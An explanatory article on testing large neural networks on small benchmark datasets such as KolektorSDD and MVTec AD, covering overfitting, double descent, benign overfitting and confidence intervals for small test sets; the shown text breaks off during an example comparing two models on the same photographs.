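# Testing large deep-learning models on small benchmark datasets

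## What does it mean to test a large model on a small dataset?

A deep-learning model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network on examples and correcting its mistakes. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, each of which consists of a fixed dataset, rules for using it, and a metric that turns a model's answers into a score.

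Some benchmarks hold millions of examples, but many hold only a few hundred or a few thousand. The models that researchers test on these small benchmarks often have millions of adjustable parameters, and occasionally more than a billion. The data may be too limited to set that many parameters well. It may also be too limited to show how good the finished model is. Practitioners often call both problems "overfitting", although they have different causes and remedies.

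### A network that inspects parts

Suppose a factory wants a network to sort photographs of its parts into good and defective. *Segmentation-Based Deep-Learning Approach for Surface-Defect Detection* (Tabernik, Šela and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example, the KolektorSDD dataset. The manufacturer Kolektor supplied 399 photographs of 50 electrical commutators (the rotating switches in electric motors), with up to eight photographs of each. A crack in the plastic is visible in 52 of the photographs, and the other 347 show sound surfaces.

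The network has 15.7 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all of them are weights in small grids that slide across the photograph and respond to patterns of light and dark. The parameters started at random values. At each step, the network processed one photograph, and the training procedure compared the output with the correct answer and adjusted the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Tabernik and colleagues trained the network for up to 6,600 steps, alternating between photographs with and without cracks. Each training run had 33 photographs with cracks, so the network processed each of those up to 100 times.

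After that much repetition, a correct answer on one of the 33 photographs is weak evidence that the network can find cracks, because it may have memorized the peculiarities of that photograph. Engineers therefore hold some data back from training. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) describes the usual division. Engineers use the training set, 50 to 70% of the data, to fit the parameters, and the validation set, 15 to 30%, to compare versions of the model and choose one. They use the test set, another 15 to 30%, only once, to judge the final version.

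The factory wants to know the generalisation error, which is the model's expected error on new examples from the same source as its data. Let f be the trained network, x a new photograph and y its true label. If every mistake counts equally, the generalisation error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the factory estimates it with the fraction of test photographs that the network gets wrong. The chance error in this estimate grows as the test set shrinks.

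A network overfits when it fits accidental features of its training data and does worse on new data as a result. If the lens was dusty only while someone photographed the cracked commutators, a network could reach a perfect training score by detecting dust, and it would fail on the production line. A perfect training score is not overfitting in itself, because fitting the training data that closely may not make the network worse on new photographs.

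The number of examples that count toward a result depends on the metric. A program that labels every Kolektor photograph as sound is right on 347 of 399, an accuracy of 87%, but finds no cracks. For this reason, Carvalho and colleagues reject accuracy as a metric for factory inspection and recommend the rates of missed defects and false alarms. The rate of missed defects matters most to the factory, and the dataset has only 52 cracked photographs for measuring it.

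### How small the benchmarks are, and how large the models

The most widely used inspection benchmark, *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019), contains 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of object and surface. Researchers often train a separate model for each kind, using 391 training photographs for hazelnuts and 60 for toothbrushes. The toothbrush test set has 12 photographs of good brushes and 30 of defective ones.

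Other fields work at a similar scale. Graph learning deals with items, called nodes, and the links between them. Its classic test is Cora, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's subject. The TU collections hold many separate graphs, such as molecules, with one label for each. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, contrast these datasets with real applications, which involve more than a million nodes or 100,000 graphs. In WNLI, a language-processing test, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on what a pronoun refers to. For medical imaging, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference, on classification and segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour pixel by pixel). Among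 the papers that had a test set, the median size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The middle half of the classification papers ranged from 98 images to 4,970, so not all of the test sets were small.

| Benchmark | Size | Typical model sizes, in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 5,354 images; 60 to 391 training images per category | 24.5 million to 1.33 billion |
| KolektorSDD | 399 images of 50 parts | 15.7 to 41.1 million |
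| Cora | about 2,700 papers | about 23,000 |
| TU collections | mostly under 1,000 graphs each | often tens of thousands |
| WNLI | just under 150 test items | 355 million to 11 billion |
| MICCAI 2023, classification | median test set of 500 images | 23.5 to 85.8 million |
| MICCAI 2023, segmentation | median test set of 62 images | about 31 million |

The MVTec AD range comes from *INP-Former++* (2025), which lists the sizes of its own model and eight competing methods. Such counts are approximate. *Dinomaly* (2024) gives 148.0 million parameters for the default version of its inspection model, while *INP-Former++* lists the same model at 132.8 million. The WNLI figures are for RoBERTa and T5, language models that Facebook and Google released in 2019. The medical rows use common designs. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the sizes of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, that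 it compared on images of the digestive tract. The segmentation figure is the size of the U-Net version that Tabernik and colleagues ran.

The graph models are tiny by comparison. A standard network for Cora reduces 1,433 word indicators per paper to 16 intermediate values, then turns those into scores for seven subjects. This takes 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 weights, or about 23,000. The network is still large for its data, because the usual set-up provides the correct subject for only 140 training papers.

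A parameter count can also overstate how much a model has to learn from the benchmark. Many models are pretrained, meaning they are trained on a large general dataset before anyone adapts them to a small specific one. PatchCore, a common reference method on MVTec AD, leaves a pretrained network unchanged, uses it to describe small patches of good parts, and stores a selection of those descriptions (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026, *Mahalanobis PatchCore*). A new photograph gets a high anomaly score if the description of one of its patches is far from all the stored ones. The method uses millions of parameters but adjusts none of them to the benchmark. The Kolektor network is the opposite case, since all its 15.7 million parameters started out random.

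### Why small benchmarks exist

Labels cost money, and the cost depends on who can supply them. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reports that about 49,000 online workers labelled ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday images. Most people can recognise a dog, but fewer can tell a hairline crack from a harmless mark, or a tumour from healthy tissue. Inspection benchmarks often also need the outline of each defect. For MVTec AD, annotators marked almost 1,900 regions to the pixel.

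The interesting cases are also rare. Bergmann and colleagues point out that manufacturers tune their processes to produce as few defective parts as possible, so there are many photographs of good parts and few of defective ones. Medicine has the same difficulty with uncommon diseases, and spending more on labelling does not increase the number of patients.

Even when the data exist, their owners may keep them secret. Ferrari and colleagues tested their method on three sets of photographs from real pharmaceutical inspection lines, but non-disclosure terms prevent them from releasing any of the sets. Privacy concerns can also keep data from being released. *Datasets* describes how Netflix published film ratings under pseudonyms for a competition, two researchers identified some of the subscribers, and the company dropped its plans for a second competition after lawsuits and a government inquiry.

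Small datasets also take little computing power to use. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, traced the influence of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 very small images. It is far larger than the benchmarks in the table, but it was small enough to use on a personal computer. Researchers could try out designs on it before running them on ImageNet, and many who learned with CIFAR-10 later used it in their own teaching.

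Once a benchmark has published scores, people keep using it to compare their results with earlier ones. In 2020, *End-to-end training of a two-stage neural network for defect detection* reported a network that classified every KolektorSDD photograph correctly. In 2026, *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* still used the same 399 photographs as one of its two test cases.

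### Five kinds of smallness

A dataset can have too few examples for training, model selection, or testing. Its examples can also come from too few independent sources or cover too few kinds of situation. Each shortage causes different problems, and a dataset may have one without the others.

Too few training examples make the model itself worse. Tabernik and colleagues tested this by removing some of the 33 cracked photographs from the training data while keeping the test data the same. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when every cracked photograph gets a higher defect score than every sound one. Their own network stayed above 99% with 25 cracked training photographs and still reached about 96% with five. DeepLabv3+, a standard pretrained network with 41.1 million parameters, fell from 98% with all 33 to 16% with five. How much performance drops evidently depends on more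 than the number of photographs.

When researchers choose a model using few examples, the choice depends partly on luck. Tabernik and colleagues tried 40 configurations of their network: five ways of marking the cracks, two loss functions (formulas for the size of an error), two image resolutions, and training with or without rotated images. They had no separate validation set. They divided the data into three groups, tested on each group after training on the other two, and picked the configuration with the best scores. It missed one crack and raised no false alarms. Because they used the same photographs to choose the configuration and to calculate its published score, that score is probably somewhat too high. A separate validation set would have avoided this, but they would have had to set aside some of the 52 photographs that showed cracks.

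A small test set makes it hard to tell how good a model is, though it doesn't change the model itself. On KolektorSDD, each defective photograph the model misses adds 1.9 percentage points to the miss rate. On the MVTec AD toothbrushes, each good brush it wrongly rejects adds 8.3 points to the false alarm rate.

A dataset can contain fewer independent sources than photographs. The 399 Kolektor images show 50 commutators. Pictures of the same commutator share its material and manufacturing history, so eight pictures of one commutator carry less information than pictures of eight different ones. Counting every photograph as independent makes the score look more precise than it is. If some pictures of a part go into the training set and others into the test set, a network can also score higher by recognising the part. Tabernik and colleagues guarded against this by keeping all images of each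 commutator in the same group.

The same caution applies to counting pixels, because neighbouring pixels come from the same patient or the same part. Millions of pixels from 62 scans therefore provide at most 62 independent examples. Within that limit, Tabernik and colleagues reasonably treat every pixel as a training example in the section of their network that locates cracks. Christodoulou and colleagues also argue, fairly, that a segmentation test provides much more information per image than a classification test, because every pixel can be right or wrong.

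A benchmark that covers too few kinds of situation can measure a model's performance precisely in those situations without showing how it will do in others, and adding more images of the same kind doesn't fix this. MVTec AD, for example, contains photographs taken under tightly controlled lighting, with 73 types of defect produced by hand, including just one for toothbrushes. A model used in a factory will meet other lighting and other defects. This difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that merely putting new backgrounds behind the MVTec AD objects lowered the performance of established methods by between 1.7 and 16 percentage points.

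Not all five shortages apply to every model. Developers usually pretrain today's large language models on enormous amounts of text, and testers then give the finished model the benchmark's questions without changing its parameters, so a shortage of training examples in the benchmark doesn't matter. With earlier models such as RoBERTa and T5, developers did adjust the parameters using the benchmark's own training examples. A shortage of examples for selecting a prompt or a version of the model matters only if someone uses the scores to make that selection. The other three shortages can still apply: a test may have too few questions, draw many of them from the same few passages, or cover only a narrow part of what people will ask.

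## Does a model with more parameters than examples always overfit?

A model with more parameters than examples does not always overfit. The Kolektor network has about 59,000 parameters for every photograph it trained on, and its best version missed only one crack. Other networks with far fewer parameters per example do badly on new data. This goes against the old rule of thumb that a model with no training errors is overfit and will typically predict poorly, a warning that Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote from a standard textbook in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

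### The classical argument

Imagine fitting the same kind of model to many training sets of the same size. Its prediction for a new example will vary from one training set to the next. Statisticians call the distance between the average prediction and the truth the bias, and the scatter around that average the variance. For squared errors,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part of the label that no model could predict. A model with few parameters can't express a complicated pattern, so its bias is high. A model with many parameters can follow every accident of its training set, so its variance is high. On this account the error traces a U as models grow, and the best model sits at the bottom of the U.

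Learning theory turns this intuition into a guarantee. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains it through the capacity of a class of models, or how flexibly the class can fit any set of labels. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is V and there are n training examples, then with high probability every model in the class has an error on new data within roughly √(V/n) of its training error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

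For neural networks, V grows with the number of parameters. If each parameter counts as one unit of capacity, the bound for a model with a million parameters and a thousand examples is √1,000, or about 32. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 32 guarantees nothing. For the Kolektor network, with 15.7 million parameters and about 266 training photographs, the bound is about 243. A model with a million parameters would need 100 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

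Even when the bound guarantees nothing, a model may still do well on the data it is used on, because the bound has to hold for every possible source of data, including sources with no pattern at all. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that the number of parameters doesn't always reflect capacity. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can separate any number of suitably placed points, however they are labelled.

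### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks can fit random labels. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with a random one from the dataset's ten classes. They kept these labels fixed during training and left the training settings unchanged. The result counts against a possible defense of the classical view, that training reaches only a small part of what a network can express, so its real capacity is modest. If training could reach only simple models, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels.

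| Network | Parameters | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training can therefore reach a large set of models, so a capacity bound is uninformative even when restricted to that set. Yet the same Inception design classified 86% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on the true labels.

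In the table, Inception and the plain network have almost the same number of parameters and the same perfect training score, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points. Inception slides small filters across the image, which suits photographs, while the plain network has no such built-in structure. The parameter count and training score don't reflect this difference.

Memorizing a small dataset takes few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where each example consists of d numbers. A colour image in CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so 5,072 weights are enough to memorize any labelling of a thousand such images.

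They also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training data perfectly. Their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so fitting the wrong labels did not wipe out what the networks had learned from the correct ones.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues trained models of increasing size on the same data and found that the test error falls twice as size increases. Among small models, it falls and then rises, as the classical argument predicts. It peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond the threshold it falls again, typically below its earlier minimum.

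One experiment used 4,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The network had one hidden layer of H units, which makes 795H + 10 parameters. It produced ten scores per image, one for each digit, so a perfect fit had to match 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers. The threshold therefore lay at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, and the error peaked there.

The cause is easiest to see in linear regression, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as one of the cleanest solvable cases. Suppose each example has p independent, normally distributed inputs, the model has one parameter per input, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². With fewer parameters than examples, ordinary least squares gives a unique best fit, and the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected error. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings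 fit perfectly. If the fitting procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1). For 100 examples this gives:

| Parameters | Error added by noise, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 parameters, only one setting reproduces all 100 noisy labels, and it usually has very large positive and negative parameters that cancel out on the training examples but not on other examples. With 1,000 parameters, many settings reproduce the labels, and the one with the smallest parameters can fit the noise using a small contribution from each.

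However, when all inputs are equally strong, as in this example, the smallest-norm fit with 1,000 parameters recovers only a tenth of the true pattern on average, so the total error can still be large. The second descent produces a useful model only if the pattern depends on a few strong features of the data.

Model size, training time and the amount of data can all determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches a training error close to zero. They expect trouble when this number is close to n, the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak in test error during a single training run. More data can also hurt, by moving a model that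 was past the threshold back to it. Some of their translation models did worse after training on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. But the researchers could not say how wide the troublesome range around the threshold is, so it is hard to know in advance whether a particular small dataset falls inside it.

The peak depends heavily on noise and on how the model is trained. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found only a plateau, which grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On the harder CIFAR-100, they found a peak even without added noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical importance of the effect, because early stopping, or ending training before the fit is perfect, should remove it. That may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it.

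Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute much of the peak to relying on a single fitted network. They gave CIFAR-10 completely random labels and measured cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident wrong answers. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.303. Near the threshold, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659. The loss was 2.303 when they averaged the predictions of 80 networks from eight runs of a noisy form of training that moves through many parameter settings.

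This comparison changes the training method as well as the averaging, so averaging alone may not explain the whole result. For ordinarily trained networks on data with 20% random labels, averaging removed the rise in error between two network sizes near the peak only when it included at least 32 networks. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove a similar rise.

### When fitting noise does little harm

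Double descent shows that a perfect fit to noisy data can be tolerable. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it is nearly optimal. They studied the smallest-norm fit to data that vary a lot along some directions (combinations of inputs) and little along others. Suppose there are k strong directions and R equally weak ones. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then costs

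σ² (k/n + n/R).

With 500 examples, 10 strong directions and 1,000 weak ones, the extra prediction error is about 0.52σ². With 50,000 weak directions, it falls to 0.03σ². The fit absorbs the noise in the weak directions, which hardly affect new predictions, but this requires many more weak directions than examples. The weak directions must also carry little variation in total, or they will distort the fit to the real pattern. The extra error therefore depends on how the data's variation is spread across directions, as well as on the number of parameters.

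This theory offers limited assurance for a dataset of 200 photographs. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) defines benign overfitting as a property of a sequence of problems whose sample size keeps growing, so the definition guarantees nothing about any particular small sample. Bartlett and colleagues give inequalities for finite samples, but they leave the constants unspecified. Their result also assumes that the true pattern is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without such an assumption, the smallest-norm fit is in general not optimal, even when the inputs have the right shape. The theory is far less developed for models beyond linear regression, according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025).

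Researchers now distinguish three kinds of overfitting. In benign overfitting, the extra error it causes shrinks to zero as the training data grow. In tempered overfitting, the extra error levels off at a constant above zero. In catastrophic overfitting, even the model's average prediction is wrong on some share of inputs. A program that copies the label of the nearest training example shows tempered overfitting. If the classes are well separated and 10% of the training labels are wrong, it mislabels about 10% of new examples, however many training examples it has.

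*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) adds that benign and tempered models memorize the same amount of noise. If a random 10% of a thousand yes-or-no labels are wrong, each model memorizes about 469 bits of noise. The models differ in how much of this noise affects their predictions on new inputs, and nobody can tell that from the training data.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes an earlier result for two-layer networks trained on a simple task with some flipped labels. Overfitting was benign when the number of inputs per example was at least of the order of n² log n, where n is the number of examples, and only tempered when there was a single input. For a thousand examples, n² log n is about seven million, far more than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so overfitting on real images may be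 benign with fewer inputs. Still, we should expect a network that fits a thousand noisy labels perfectly to lose some accuracy on new data.

### What restrains a large model on little data

Part of the restraint comes from the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues explain it for linear models. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, corrects the model after one example or a small batch. If the parameters w start at zero, each step adds a multiple of an example's inputs to w, so the result always has the form

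w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ.

Training therefore sets only n independent numbers, even if w contains millions. If the fit is perfect, n equations determine those numbers, and the solution is the smallest-norm w that fits the data.

A small norm is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of fit on MNIST and got a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

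Wilson (2025) argues more generally in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model does well if its design or training favours simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones. When Wilson fitted polynomials to datasets of different sizes, a degree-15 polynomial with penalties that increased with the power of each term matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, including on the smallest datasets.

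Wilson also argues that a decades-old bound covers such cases. Fix a code for describing models before looking at the data, and let K be the number of bits the code needs for the trained model. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. Using a refined bound of this type, researchers have certified that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The bound is much weaker for small datasets. To keep the square-root term below 0.1 with 95% confidence, a model trained on a thousand examples must have a description of at most 24 bits. That is enough to pick one model from a list of about 17 million drawn up in advance, but far too little to describe what a network learns from scratch.

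Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a model's simplicity depends on the code used to describe it, since a model with a short description in one code can have a long one in another. Wilson's bound still holds for any code chosen in advance, but it is useful only if that code gives a short description to a model that fits the data, which depends on the problem. Preferring simple models therefore relies on an assumption about the data, one that is good for many natural images.

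Regularisation is a family of techniques that discourage a model from closely fitting accidents of its training data. Developers may penalise large parameters, switch off random parts of the network during training, or alter the training images slightly at each pass. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got 59.8% test accuracy with none of these, 73.0% with altered images alone, and 77.8% with all three. On CIFAR-10, regularisation added only about three points. Regularisation therefore improves accuracy, but it does not explain why large networks can classify new images at all.

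Pretraining is often the strongest limit on overfitting to a small dataset, because the model has already done most of its learning on other data. *Small Data Explainer* (Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how large pretrained models acquire broad representations that people can adapt with little data. For example, the pretrained layers of ResNet50 turn each image into 2,048 numbers. If developers leave those layers unchanged and train only a final layer to separate good parts from defective ones, they fit only 2,049 parameters.

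Even those could memorize a few hundred photographs. But the 2,048 numbers already reflect shapes and textures, so a small adjustment is more likely to follow a real difference between the parts. Wilson's bound includes the same advantage, because the pretrained parameters were fixed before anyone looked at the small dataset. They can therefore count as part of the code and add nothing to K.

All these restraints can fail:

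- The simplest pattern may be the wrong one. In the factory with the dusty lens, a preference for simple solutions favours detecting the dust.
- The pretraining data may have little in common with the task. That may be why the pretrained DeepLabv3+ did so much worse than the Kolektor network with only five cracked photographs, though the two networks also differ in design.
- The task may not suit neural networks. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, compared networks with spline models, which join simple curves, on tasks that require predicting a number. The networks were more sensitive to overfitting on most datasets and gained less from regularisation. Some large models even collapse on small engineering datasets.

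### Why the evidence has to come from held-out data

In the random-label experiment, Inception scored 100% on its training data whether it was trained on true labels or on random ones, which taught it nothing useful. A large network's perfect training score is therefore almost no evidence of how well it will perform on new data. A poor training score is more informative, since it shows that the model or its training is inadequate even for familiar examples. For small datasets, the theory can't predict performance on new data either, because its bounds are too loose to be useful or rest on assumptions that nobody can check from a few hundred examples, so performance has to be measured on data the model has not trained on.

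Once training ends, the network is a fixed rule that is right or wrong on each held-out test example, so the chance error in its score depends on the number of test examples, not the number of parameters. A reviewer therefore has no good reason to reject a result merely because the model has 15 million parameters and the dataset has 399 images.

The ratio of parameters to examples is not well defined. *Self-Shielded Multigroup Microscopic Cross Section Generation Using Targeted Artificial Neural Networks* (Nichols, Whewell and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on 7,204 simulations of nuclear fuel to predict how strongly its atoms interact with neutrons. The largest network has about 1.54 million parameters, or 214 per simulation. Its average error was 0.103% on the training data and 0.112% on 1,500 new simulations. A smaller network, which handled some especially difficult values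 for plutonium, has 13 parameters per simulation but a wider gap between its training error (0.369%) and its error on new simulations (0.475%).

The large network has more parameters per example than the small one, yet it overfitted less. But it predicts 2,860 values per simulation and the small one predicts 25, so the large network has fewer parameters per predicted value (about 0.07, compared with 0.5). Simulated data also contain little noise, and Nichols and colleagues stopped training early, so both networks were less likely to overfit than one trained on a few hundred inconsistently labelled photographs.

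A large parameter count does make it more harmful to have pictures of the same part in both the training and test sets. A network that can memorize the whole training set may get near-copies in the test set right from memory, which makes its test score almost as uninformative as its training score.

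## How precisely can a few hundred test examples measure a model?

A test on a few hundred examples typically measures a model's accuracy to within three to six percentage points. That is enough to tell a good inspection network from a poor one, but not to confirm a one-point gain, the typical improvement in medical imaging papers.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a finished network classifies a share p of all possible photographs correctly, and an engineer tests it on n photographs drawn at random. Give each photograph a score of 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of the scores has variance np(1 − p). The accuracy is the sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error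 in the measured accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

When the number of test examples, n, is large, about 95% of tests on n randomly drawn examples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, p. For a network that is right 90% of the time, a test on 100 photographs has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so the 95% margin is 5.9 percentage points either way.

| Test examples | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% | Margin at 99% |
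|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. For a miss rate, n is the number of defective examples, which is 52 on KolektorSDD. The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), the score on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100.

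Segmentation papers usually report an average of per-image scores. The most common score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size. The standard error of the average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across the n test images. If s is 0.15, a test on 62 images has a 95% margin of error of 0.037. A larger test set shrinks the standard error but not s. Few papers report either number for an independent test set. Among the MICCAI 2023 papers, Christodoulou and colleagues found only five on segmentation, and none on classification, that reported a standard deviation for one.

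### Small tests and near-perfect scores

At 99% accuracy on 100 examples, the table implies an interval from 97% to 101%. The formula assumes that the chance error follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a test is small or a score is close to 0 or 100%. The true accuracy, p, is also unknown in practice, so people use the measured accuracy instead. If a model answers all 20 questions of a test correctly, this gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain to be 100%.

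Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each at several test sizes. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which redraws the test examples with replacement many times and uses the spread of the resulting scores, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

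The shortfall at 100 questions is modest, but better methods cost nothing. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It contains every value of p that satisfies

|measured accuracy − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error here is calculated from each candidate p rather than from the measured accuracy, so the interval doesn't shrink to a single point at a perfect score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval equally. This method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, uses the test results to update that assumption to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong), and takes the middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, it gives almost the same interval, 84% to 99.9%.

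The Kolektor network missed one crack in 52. The simple formula gives an interval for the miss rate from −1.8% to 5.7%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 10.1%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, also uses Wilson intervals for its small groups of questions. One of its rates is 22.9% (8 of 35 responses), with an interval from 12.1% to 39.0%.

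The number of test cases needed for a reliable confidence interval depends on the metric and on the method used to compute the interval. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, took the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. Reliable intervals needed anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Metrics that average over classes needed more than metrics that pool all the cases, which makes sense, because averaging gives a rare class with few examples as much influence as a common one. One popular refinement of the bootstrap worked well for many metrics but failed badly for medians.

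André and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies seeking approval for medical devices with AI. Draft US guidance on AI benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

### A guarantee that ignores the number of parameters

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that needs no bell curve and holds for any number of examples. If the n scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then

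P(|measured accuracy − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured accuracy − p| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, the bound gives a margin of 13.6 points for 100 examples, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.4 for 10,000. At 90% accuracy, these margins are more than twice as wide as those from the standard error, partly because the bound must also hold at an accuracy of 50%, where scores vary most. André and colleagues mention an alternative, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which accounts for how much the observed scores vary.

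Hoeffding's bound doesn't depend on any property of the model, so the number of parameters has no effect on the margin. The capacity bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced, because training uses the data to choose the model. A fresh test set played no part in that choice, so Hoeffding's bound has to hold for only one model. Similarly, the bound based on a model's description length loses its length term when the error on a fresh test set replaces the training error.

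The guarantee holds only if the test examples are fresh, meaning that no one used them to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

### When a model makes no mistakes

Suppose a neural network inspecting factory parts catches all 60 defective parts in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of catching all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. A network with a miss rate of 4.9% would get a perfect result in 5% of tests, so the factory can conclude with 95% confidence only that the network misses less than about 5% of defects.

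In general, n defects without a miss give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below a given limit, a factory needs:

| Miss rate to rule out | Defects needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the requirement considerably. To stay below 2% with one miss allowed, the factory needs 236 defects instead of 149.

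In 2020, a network correctly classified all the photographs in KolektorSDD, 52 with cracks and 347 without. Even if the photographs were independent and nobody had used them to choose the network, its true miss rate could be as high as 5.6%, at 95% confidence. The limit on its false alarm rate is lower, 0.9%, because there were more photographs without cracks. MVTec AD has only 30 defective toothbrushes, so by the same calculation, a model that detects all of them could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5%.

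### Comparing two models on the same examples

When two models take separate tests, the chance errors of both affect the difference between their scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

If model A scores 92% on one set of 1,000 photographs and model B scores 90% on another, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points. The 95% margin of error is 2.5 points, so A's two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

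Testing both models on the same photographs is more informative, because neither model can benefit from an easier set. The comparison then depends only on the photographs where one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the 1,000 results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 880 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 60 |

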